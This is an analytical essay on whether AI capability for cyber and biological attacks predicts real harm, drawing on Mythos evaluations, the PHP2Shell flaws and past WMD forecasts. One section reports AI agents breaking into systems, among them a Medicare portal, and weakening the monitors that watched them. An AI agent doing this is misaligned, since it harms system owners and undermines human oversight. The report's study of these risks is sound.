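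The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. In May 2026 the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the practical gain lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered than in finding more flaws.

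The British government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can complete a whole attack on a simulated network. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on these exercises. Epoch notes that Mythos completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no other model had finished, in three of ten attempts. However, according to Quinn, the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

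Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that the benefit of such models may depend on how well skilled people direct them and check their output. This limits what a novice gains, but it offers little protection against professional gangs and intelligence services, which already employ skilled people.

GPT-5.5 gives a rough indication of what happens when a somewhat weaker model is more widely available. Sceptics pointed out that its launch had caused no catastrophe, but only a few weeks had passed when Epoch wrote, and attackers need time to learn a new tool. Epoch expected that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

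Spreading the defensive benefits without the offensive ones is also hard. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, compares the problem to medicine, where doctors can't learn to treat poisoning without learning about poisons. A model that can find and repair flaws also contains the knowledge needed to attack them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs some 70 per cent of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server. The disclosure of the flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, was an unplanned test of what happens when a severe weakness suddenly becomes public.

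The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024. At the time, nobody could see a way to exploit it, and every proposed repair risked breaking other software. The small security team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work repeatedly stalled. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

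AI-assisted audits then showed that the danger was practical. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on 30 July and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another route of attack on 24 August. Within four weeks, a weakness that had seemed theoretical for two years had become practical for at least three teams. For some people, a hint was enough to find it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, quotes Dan Lorenc, who heard on a Friday in October that something was coming in PHP and says his team found the flaw for itself that night.

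The maintainers spent about ten weeks preparing fixes and quietly getting them to the largest web hosts. On 20 October, before the planned announcement, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online, so Lorenc decided to release the fixed versions early. Attackers had not yet caused much disruption, but many organisations took their websites down as a precaution while they installed the fixes. *A.I. Has Made It Easy to Brute Force the Internet* (Heer, 2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that these included German and Finnish government sites and some European hospitals and schools. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Japanese banks went offline.

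Many people tried to exploit the flaws. By 28 October, the security firm GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts against its decoy servers and two confirmed successes, both from the same address (GreyNoise, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026), or roughly one success per 100,000 attempts. This ratio would not hold everywhere, because decoys are not a random sample of real servers and many of the attempts were automatic. Still, it shows that willingness to attack far exceeded the ability to succeed in the first week.

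Several early reports of success were premature. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one security company withdrew its claim that the flaws had led to a break-in at a European government agency. On 26 October, the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws, but not how widely, and there was still no report of mass exploitation that day. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful attacks that a researcher recorded on decoys set up to make the attack easy. He said they proved that the attack was real, but not that it worked reliably elsewhere.

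Most would-be attackers lacked an attack that worked on ordinary servers. Greig (2026) reported on 23 October, in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that dozens of experts thought most of the published examples worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security firm Trail of Bits had built a better attack, which its chief executive said worked on standard servers under normal load, but kept it private. Exploiting the flaws was therefore feasible for a few highly skilled teams but not for the hundreds of others trying.

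The most serious known campaign also came from a skilled group. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes findings by the security company Dream, which attributes the campaign to a Chinese actor because of the language, tools and AI models it used. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls of the type they wanted, narrowed the list to 240 by country and software version, and broke into 24. In 22 of those, they only left themselves a way to return. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the American government. If Dream is right, the attackers could have disrupted two dozen networks but mostly chose to keep quiet access.

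Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the good outcome to months of confidential preparation, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and luck. However, Amazon had seen attempts to exploit the flaws as early as 17 October, which suggests that a few attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. In November PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Many servers will stay unpatched for months or years.

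By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of break-ins can't answer that, because it could reflect either effective precautions or an exaggerated threat. The case is better evidence about timing. The maintainers had the fix ready when the danger became public because the people who found the flaws told them first. A criminal group that found the next flaw with the same tools would have good reason to keep it secret.

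Before the PHP announcement, the cryptographer Matthew Green had written that the internet was dry tinder and was safe only because "teenagers haven't found the matches yet". In October a great many people looked for ways to attack it. Most failed, which supports Green's view that lack of means, rather than lack of motive, protects ordinary websites.

### Why criminals rarely seek catastrophe

The motives that commonly lead to crime rarely lead people to seek mass destruction. An extortionist needs victims who are alive and able to pay, and does best by attracting little government attention. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut a pipeline that carried nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The gang responsible announced that it wanted to make money and not to cause problems for society. American investigators soon recovered much of the ransom, and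 the gang disbanded, at least under that name.

In the expected-harm formula, N is therefore very large for theft and small for catastrophic attacks, even when both would use the same tools. An increase in fraud is weak evidence that a catastrophic attack is becoming more likely. Accidents are a partial exception, since criminals who attack a hospital or a fuel supplier can do more damage than they intend.

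### Why states that could damage infrastructure seldom do

States are best able to cause large-scale damage through cyberattacks. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. Attacks like these are still rare. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that only 20 pairs had engaged in cyber conflict, most of it minor.

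Fear of retaliation, an obvious explanation for restraint in cyberattacks as it was for gas in the Second World War, fits Russia's invasion of Ukraine badly. A state that blacks out a rival's cities invites a response in kind or with missiles, but Russia was already at war and Ukraine could not threaten it with anything much worse. Russian hackers also had years of experience inside Ukrainian networks. They disabled thousands of satellite modems on the day of the invasion in 2022 and cut off a telephone company with some 24 million customers in December 2023, yet Russia did far more damage to the power grid with missiles and drones.

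The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers an explanation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), based on Russian operations against Ukraine before the full invasion. Hackers depend on going unnoticed inside systems that others designed and run, which he argues makes it hard to achieve speed, intensity and control together. A destructive operation needs long preparation, and one done quickly tends to be weak or to have unintended effects. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, one of the most harmful cyberattacks in history, against Ukraine. They could not control where it went, and it spread to companies around the world, doing about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate.

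Labour is a large part of the difficulty of mounting cyberattacks. In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Max Smeets argues that states struggle to build military cyber forces because they need skilled people and an organisation to coordinate them as well as technical tools. Rebecca Slayton estimated in 2017 that Stuxnet very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. Such an attack is poor value for a government that could bomb the target instead, although a covert attack may be worth the extra money when bombing would start a war.

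States therefore treat cyberattacks much as armed groups treat exotic weapons. They use them where they work better than the alternatives, mainly for spying, theft and small-scale disruption, and turn to older weapons when they want reliable destruction.

Many states also prefer to hold access in reserve. In February 2024 the United States and its allies warned that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of American utilities and transport companies, in some cases at least five years earlier, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a future crisis. Such access resembles an unused nuclear arsenal. The years without an attack show that China has not had sufficient reason to carry one out, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do in a war over Taiwan.

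AI could weaken the labour barrier more than the others. If software can do 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign, a government needs fewer specialists for each operation, and states or groups that never had enough specialists could attempt more operations. Fear of retaliation would restrain such groups less than it restrains major powers. Mythos's three successes were in a simulated industrial network with no active defenders, which is very different from a real power company, so they show only that part of the barrier has started to weaken.

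### When an AI agent breaks in by itself

Cyberattacks can also happen without a human motive. Companies now run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some agents have broken into computers without any person wanting them to. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the government learned of the breach only in September, and that the prime minister thought its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

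According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. A few days later, ABC News reported two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in finishing their work, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

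The harm in these cases was small. Companies decide which incidents they publish, so outsiders can't calculate how often agents do this. But the reasons for restraint among criminals and states do not apply to agents, which do not need to be paid and do not fear prison. The number of attempted break-ins depends on how many agents people use, what access they give them and how often an ordinary task leads to an attempt. Once an agent can break into a system, technical ability predicts harm more directly than it does for human attackers.

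Incentives still affect the companies that build and run the agents. An expert quoted in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) argues that these companies should face criminal charges when their AI hacks somebody. Such liability would give companies a reason to restrict what their agents can access, even though it could not deter the agents themselves.

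## Forecasts that reasoned from feasibility, and how they turned out

The wave of AI crime that Murray looked for in 2025 seemed feasible but was slow to appear. Older warnings about weapons of mass destruction have had decades to come true, and several included a number and a deadline. They are a useful test of whether feasibility predicts what happens, although few of the forecasters considered feasibility alone, and some mainly wanted to push governments to act.

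### The nuclear powers of the 1970s

In a memo dated 12 February 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, US Defense Department officials predicted that eight more would acquire them over roughly the next ten years (Squassoni, 2021, *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*). The officials had considered why a capable country might hold back, including cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions and moral pressure.

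On 21 March President Kennedy told reporters that he saw the possibility of a world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". He gave no probability. He also told them there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful", meaning in banning nuclear tests. Later writers have often dropped the condition or raised the number. The introduction to Squassoni's collection, for example, has Kennedy warning of 25 new nuclear states, but his figure included existing ones.

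By the end of 1973, only China and, by most accounts, Israel had joined the original four. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and there were seven or eight nuclear powers by the end of the decade. With South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, six more countries have built nuclear devices since the memo, so even the Defense Department's lower forecast has not come true in 63 years.

Forecasts like these were common. *Predicting Proliferation: The History of the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed predictions by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War. Most were too pessimistic, especially those by the independent experts.

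### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security specialists, and 85 replied. In his introduction to the results, Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, wrote that terrorists "will use weapons of mass destruction if allowed the opportunity". This is close to a technological imperative for armed groups. The specialists gave these probabilities:

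| Attack | Average, within 5 years | Average, within 10 years | Median, within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 16.4% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 19.7% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20.1% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 27.1% | 39.8% | 40% |

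The deadlines passed in 2010 and 2015. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, report that none of these attacks had happened by the time they wrote. Whether the predicted chemical attacks happened depends partly on how a chemical attack is defined, because the chlorine bombs in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 killed people with their explosives rather than with the gas.

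The specialists also predicted how many more countries would get nuclear weapons, with median answers of two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. The twenty-year period ended in 2025, and at most one more country had acquired them. North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons but first tested one in October 2006, so whether it counts as new depends on the date chosen. Montgomery and Sagan (2009) warn in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* that such dates are often ambiguous.

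Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, only three expected fewer than two new nuclear states. If countries acquired the bomb independently of one another, at an average rate of six new nuclear states in twenty years, the chance of seeing one or none would be under 2 per cent. Countries influence one another, which makes such quiet periods more likely, but the forecast was still very probably too high.

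Lugar said that his survey was not a scientific poll, but few who cited it repeated the warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that mentioned the survey, and only 14 criticised its methods or results. Lugar had also put the combined risk of any of these attacks at up to 70 per cent over ten years, without explaining how he got the figure. In an appendix to the same study, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) list a news article whose headline turned this into a 70 per cent chance of nuclear terrorism, and an academic paper that applied the 29.2 per cent to the United States alone, although the question had been about the whole world.

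In the Wall Street Journal in 2005, Carl Bialik suggested that such surveys could be expected to produce high numbers, because a greater risk makes experts' knowledge more valuable and the politicians who commission the surveys usually want to raise awareness. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular answer was insincere.

### How much one quiet decade shows

The specialists were not necessarily as wrong about attacks. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (December 2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid, but a 16 per cent chance of an attack means that it probably won't happen.

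*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) gives the example of a general who claims a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The loss alone does not show whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. The usual solution is to collect many forecasts and check whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. This is hard in national security because important events are rare, officials seldom state probabilities, and many of their judgements are secret.

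The Lugar survey shows how far a single decade can take us. Suppose the specialists' average ten-year answers were correct and the four kinds of attack were independent. The chance of a decade with no attack would then have been:

(1 − 0.292) × (1 − 0.326) × (1 − 0.305) × (1 − 0.398) ≈ 0.20

A sceptic who gave each of the four attacks a 5 per cent chance would have put the chance of a quiet decade at 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. That is about four times the chance implied by the other view. Someone who found the two views equally credible in 2005 should have been about 80 per cent confident in the sceptic's view by 2015.

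Lugar pointed out, however, that the risks are not independent. A group that can carry out one kind of attack may be able to carry out another. In the most extreme case, the rarer attacks would happen only in decades that also had a dirty bomb. The specialists' estimates would then imply a 60 per cent chance of a quiet decade, and the sceptic's a 95 per cent chance, so confidence in the sceptic should rise only from 50 to 61 per cent. The following decade was also quiet. If the same probabilities applied to it, confidence in the sceptic should reach 71 per cent, compared with 94 per cent if the risks were independent.

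Booker and colleagues call the specialists' predictions poor. But when they updated the survey's nuclear estimate, as an illustration, to account for the years without an attack, the average ten-year probability fell only from 29.2 to 23.2 per cent. This small change suggests that the record is weak evidence against the attack forecasts. If the chance of an attack were 50 per cent per decade, the probability of seeing none would fall below 5 per cent only after five decades.

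Higher estimates are easier to test. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told a congressional hearing that he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20 per cent, or possibly 10. Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that 20 per cent a year compounds to nearly 90 per cent over ten years, and favoured an estimate about ten times lower. If the chance had stayed at 20 per cent, the probability of the nineteen quiet years since then would have been about 1 per cent. At 10 per cent a year it would have been 14 per cent, and at 2 per cent a year, 68 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against 20 per cent, but it doesn't show whether the true risk was 2 per cent or almost nothing.

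### An attack by the end of 2013

In December 2008 a commission that Congress had set up, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, predicted that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The WMD Commission's *The Clock Is Ticking* repeats the full sentence, including the opening condition, which many news reports left out.

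Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* criticises the commission for never explaining, in more than a hundred pages, how it arrived at "more likely than not", except to say that it had talked to many experts. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, the physician Amesh Adalja traces the prediction to what he calls the standard narrative, which holds that dangerous organisms are easy to find in nature and that scientific advances have made once-difficult experiments simple. He had often lectured along these lines himself. When audience members asked why no large attack had happened if it was so easy, he had no answer that satisfied him until he found one in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on expertise and organisation.

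No biological or nuclear attack caused mass casualties by the deadline, but whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. In *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commission member Henry Sokolski told the Arms Control Association that "a single letter bomb that might kill one or several people" could satisfy the government estimate behind the prediction. A few weeks earlier, Graham had noted that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars.

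In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing the toxin ricin to President Obama and a senator. Nobody died. This counts as the attack the commission predicted, eight months before its deadline, only on the loosest definition, one that does not require mass destruction.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They also judged that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, although the State Department's analysts dissented. The agencies had low confidence in their judgement of whether Saddam Hussein would share such weapons with al-Qaeda. Even so, President Bush warned in January 2003 that Saddam could give hidden weapons to terrorists, and the United States invaded in March. Inspectors then found no stockpiles, only some munitions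 from before 1991.

The journalist Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The war also drove some of Saddam's former officials into an alliance with al-Qaeda, the connection the invasion was supposed to prevent, and al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch then used crude chemical bombs.

Analysts misjudged Iraq by reasoning from motive as well as feasibility. Iraq had made and used chemical weapons in the 1980s and still had people who knew how to make them. Saddam wanted such weapons and had obstructed inspectors, so analysts assumed he must be hiding something. They had also badly underestimated his nuclear programme before the 1991 war and did not want to repeat the error. After his capture, Saddam told his interrogators that he had feared Iran more than the United States and had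 not wanted to look weak. Most analysts had not taken that explanation for his behaviour seriously.

### Dangers that forecasters underestimated

Forecasters have also expected capabilities to arrive later than they did. In the late 1940s the CIA thought the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. General Groves, who had run the American project, expected the Soviets to take up to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test, the CIA was still giving the same estimate.

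The Americans did not doubt that Stalin wanted a bomb, but they misjudged his ability to build one. Groves thought the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore and too weak an industry, but it obtained ore from Eastern Europe and an American design from its spies. A better analysis of feasibility would have improved the forecast.

Western governments misjudged the Soviet biological programme for a different reason. They knew that the Soviet Union had capable microbiologists, and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979 made them suspicious. But the Soviet Union hid the work in civilian institutes, and Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad laboratory, defected to Britain in 1989. The United States had also decided in 1969 that biological weapons added little to its nuclear arsenal, and some American officials seem to have assumed that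 Soviet leaders would agree.

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA repeatedly warned that al-Qaeda was planning something large. According to CTC Sentinel, senior officials were too preoccupied with states such as Iraq to take an armed group seriously as a threat. A forecaster who ranked dangers by the sophistication of the technology would also have missed the attacks, because the hijackers needed only knives and some flying lessons. In 1962, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote about Pearl Harbor that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". After 2001, American officials did the opposite and treated exotic attacks as likely because they could imagine them.

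### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If people act on a warning and prevent the outcome, the warning can later look like a bad forecast. Kennedy wanted his audience to support a test ban, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial one that August. In January 1965 a presidential Committee on Nuclear Proliferation advised that a major American effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding the spread of nuclear weapons". The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and according to the introduction to Squassoni's collection, most observers credit it with the main role in stopping the spread. If they are right, Kennedy's numbers may have been a reasonable estimate of how far nuclear weapons would have spread without the treaty.

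A forecaster could use this defence to excuse any failed warning, so it should count only if the preventive action happened and reached the actors who would otherwise have caused the harm. Kennedy's warning meets this test fairly well. American pressure helped to end the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes, and inspections made secret work riskier elsewhere. But many countries that could have sought the bomb never started a programme, and nobody can say how many would have started one without the treaty.

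The defence is much weaker for the 2008 commission. In January 2010 it repeated its prediction and gave the US government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack (WMD Commission, 2010). So by its own account the world had not acted decisively in the first of the five years, yet no attack came in any of the five.

Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by giving two probabilities, such as 60 per cent if governments do nothing and 20 per cent if they sign a treaty. Others can then score the forecast whose condition came true. The other forecast stays untested, but the forecaster can't switch to it afterwards. The Defense Department's officials had begun to think this way in 1963, when their memo compared the spread of nuclear weapons with and without a test ban.

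A forecast that proves wrong can still have been a reasonable warning. A 5 per cent risk of enormous harm may justify a precaution with few downsides, but a government needs much stronger evidence to start a war.

### Whether forecasters who studied motives did better

Famous failures are a biased sample of forecasts, because people rarely remember an analyst who correctly said that a country would not build the bomb. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) avoided this problem by collecting almost 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Close to 80 per cent of those he could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, which he attributes to the agencies learning from their early failures.

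This is the best evidence that analysts can forecast proliferation by studying motives. In June 1963, U.S. intelligence agencies set out to estimate both the "capabilities and intentions" of potential nuclear states in *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*. *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (Rostow, 1964) urged American officials to examine the political and military factors behind each country's decision. Kennedy therefore gave his alarming public warning while his own intelligence agencies were getting better at this kind of forecasting.

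However, Miller's result does not show that motives predict better than capability. New programmes are so rare that analysts can score well by always answering "no". A fair comparison would need two groups of forecasters to answer the same questions in advance, one using capability and the other using motives and organisation. Nobody seems to have done this for catastrophic weapons.

Forecasts based on motives have also failed. Mearsheimer was wrong about Ukraine, and the analysts who studied Saddam's intentions were wrong about Iraq. Solingen examined the risks of predicting proliferation in a 2010 chapter about Japan. Theorists who thought threats drive countries to arm had repeatedly expected Japan to build nuclear weapons, which it clearly had the means to do. Her own theory, that leaders who depend on foreign trade avoid such programmes, implied that Japan would continue to abstain,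 and so far it has. Both predictions were based on motives, which shows that analysts can easily choose the wrong motive.

Perry World House's *East Asia's Nuclear Drift* reports that discussion of states in the region acquiring their own nuclear weapons has moved from the fringe into mainstream strategic debate. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) describe a growing debate over whether the United States should accept nuclear-armed allies there, and consider the case for doing so extremely weak. If Japan or South Korea does build a bomb, the theorists who always expected it would deserve little credit, even if they seemed vindicated, because they set no deadline and so no delay could have counted against their forecast.

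Forecasts based on organisation have hardly been tested. Hymans and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley published their books after most of the programmes they describe had ended, so they were explaining outcomes they already knew. Researchers could now use their theories to make predictions with specific dates about current programmes.

A few long-range tests exist. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes exercises in which experts forecast 10 and 25 years ahead, and suggests nuclear proliferation as a fair subject because it changes slowly. In results that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2023, specialists beat generalists at predicting proliferation, but not changes to national borders. Knowledge of the subject evidently helps, but the study did not separate knowledge of reactors from knowledge of politics.

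A good record on ordinary questions may not help much in forecasting the rarest events. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

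## How AI threat models weigh feasibility, and whether they weigh it too much

AI developers have less time than nuclear forecasters had, because they must decide before releasing a model whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe. They base that decision on a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, the steps and means they would use, and how likely each step is. A threat model that focuses mainly on what attackers could do with AI may repeat the error of many nuclear proliferation forecasts, which assumed that anyone able to act was likely to do so.

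### From a test result to a safeguard

Most leading developers have published a safety policy built around capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Google DeepMind. Staff first identify plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with a model, including what kinds of people might try. They then choose tasks that stand in for the abilities those people would need, and score the model on them.

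If the scores stay below the threshold, the company can argue that serious misuse is implausible because the model isn't capable enough to help. If they cross it, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors users, limits access to people it has vetted and protects the model from theft. Testers then try to break these safeguards. They get advantages such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than they can. Staff take attackers' willingness into account mainly at the start, when they decide which attackers to consider, and after that the decision depends on what the model can do.

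Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic placed its Mythos 5 model between the two. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and kept its biological safeguards unchanged. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the verdict depends heavily on exercises with human participants, which at Anthropic have usually involved only a few people.

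A threshold can therefore be much less precise than the word suggests. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that even CB-1 was too loosely specified to judge with confidence. Anthropic added that many existing models had already crossed CB-2 on a very literal reading.

Companies also disagree about which abilities need a threshold. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classed its model as "High" risk under its policy, which required safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the stronger result did not trigger any required safeguards, but the company voluntarily restricted the model.

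### More dangerous than what?

Many threat models try to estimate marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could do without it. The estimate depends on what the technology is compared with. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. CSIS recommends comparing it with whatever the particular attacker already has. A developer could also compare its model with those its rivals have released, which would make almost any new model appear to add little risk.

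Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each release raises the risk of an attack by 10 per cent above its previous level. No single release looks important, but together they raise the risk by 61 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for reporting both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given that other developers exist. The marginal figure helps a company decide whether holding back one model would achieve anything. Governments also need the absolute figure, because they can restrict all five companies at once.

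### How developers describe attackers

Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Some were quite specific. The coding company Magic described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe who might carry out a cyberattack or use a weapon of mass destruction. Most major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had published no descriptions.

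Vague descriptions of attackers make test results hard to interpret. Two companies can both report that a model gives "experts" little help when one means doctoral students and the other means veterans of a weapons programme. To prevent this, Zhang divides each of his six attacker attributes into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Uses ordinary chat interfaces | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
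| Prior knowledge of the subject | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone with very little money, has access to a university laboratory and has spent months planning. This person already knows the science, so testing whether a model can answer biology questions would reveal little about the danger. A better test would give trained scientists a planning problem and measure how much the model helps. For a gang of five criminals with money and good AI skills but little knowledge of their target, Zhang suggests testing whether the model speeds up their research.

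The tiers for money are based partly on what attackers have spent. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money, and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme about $69 million. Figures like these can help identify an unrealistic threat model. The attacker Magic imagines would be far richer than most real terrorists, though not richer than a successful ransomware gang.

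Since the profile leaves out motive, a developer could complete it for a type of attacker that does not exist. Estimating risk from a profile would also require knowing how many such attackers there are and how often they try.

### Models that count attempts

Some researchers have tried to supply those numbers. In December 2025 *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presented nine models of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Its method has six steps:

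1. Choose a set of attacks that represents the wider danger.
2. Break each attack into stages, and add the number of attackers, their attempts per year and the damage per success.
3. Estimate each quantity without AI, using past cases and expert review.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that could indicate a change in those quantities.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI system could pass tests of a given difficulty.
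6. Draw thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm, most of all for phishing. AI that could pass every test raised it further. Across the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

However, nine human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, and the researchers used AI models to simulate experts for the other eight. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted that better AI would make attacks less harmful, partly because they gave narrower ranges than their starting ones. The researchers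 warn readers not to use the exact numbers for decisions yet. They also left out any improvement in defences, so the totals could be too high.

The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, but a number of attackers has no limit. But the disagreement also suggests that adding willingness to a threat model brings in the quantities that experts know least about.

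*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposed in July 2026 that all companies base their misuse thresholds on expected harm. As an illustration, it estimated that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year to the world's cybercrime losses, from a baseline of $500 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the increase would come from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders also use AI. Even if better defences prevented all of those added losses, about $18 billion would remain. The paper describes its inputs as the researchers' own assumptions, so the $68 billion mainly shows how such a calculation would work.

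The same method produced no number for biology. In cybercrime, researchers can check their estimates against breach reports and simulated attacks. For sophisticated biological attacks, they have almost no attempts to count, no complete attack from which to estimate the chance of success, and only hypothetical death tolls. The paper also found no single AI test that covered the whole process, left room for models to improve, and had been checked by several independent groups. It concluded that the evidence was too thin to set a quantitative minimum standard.

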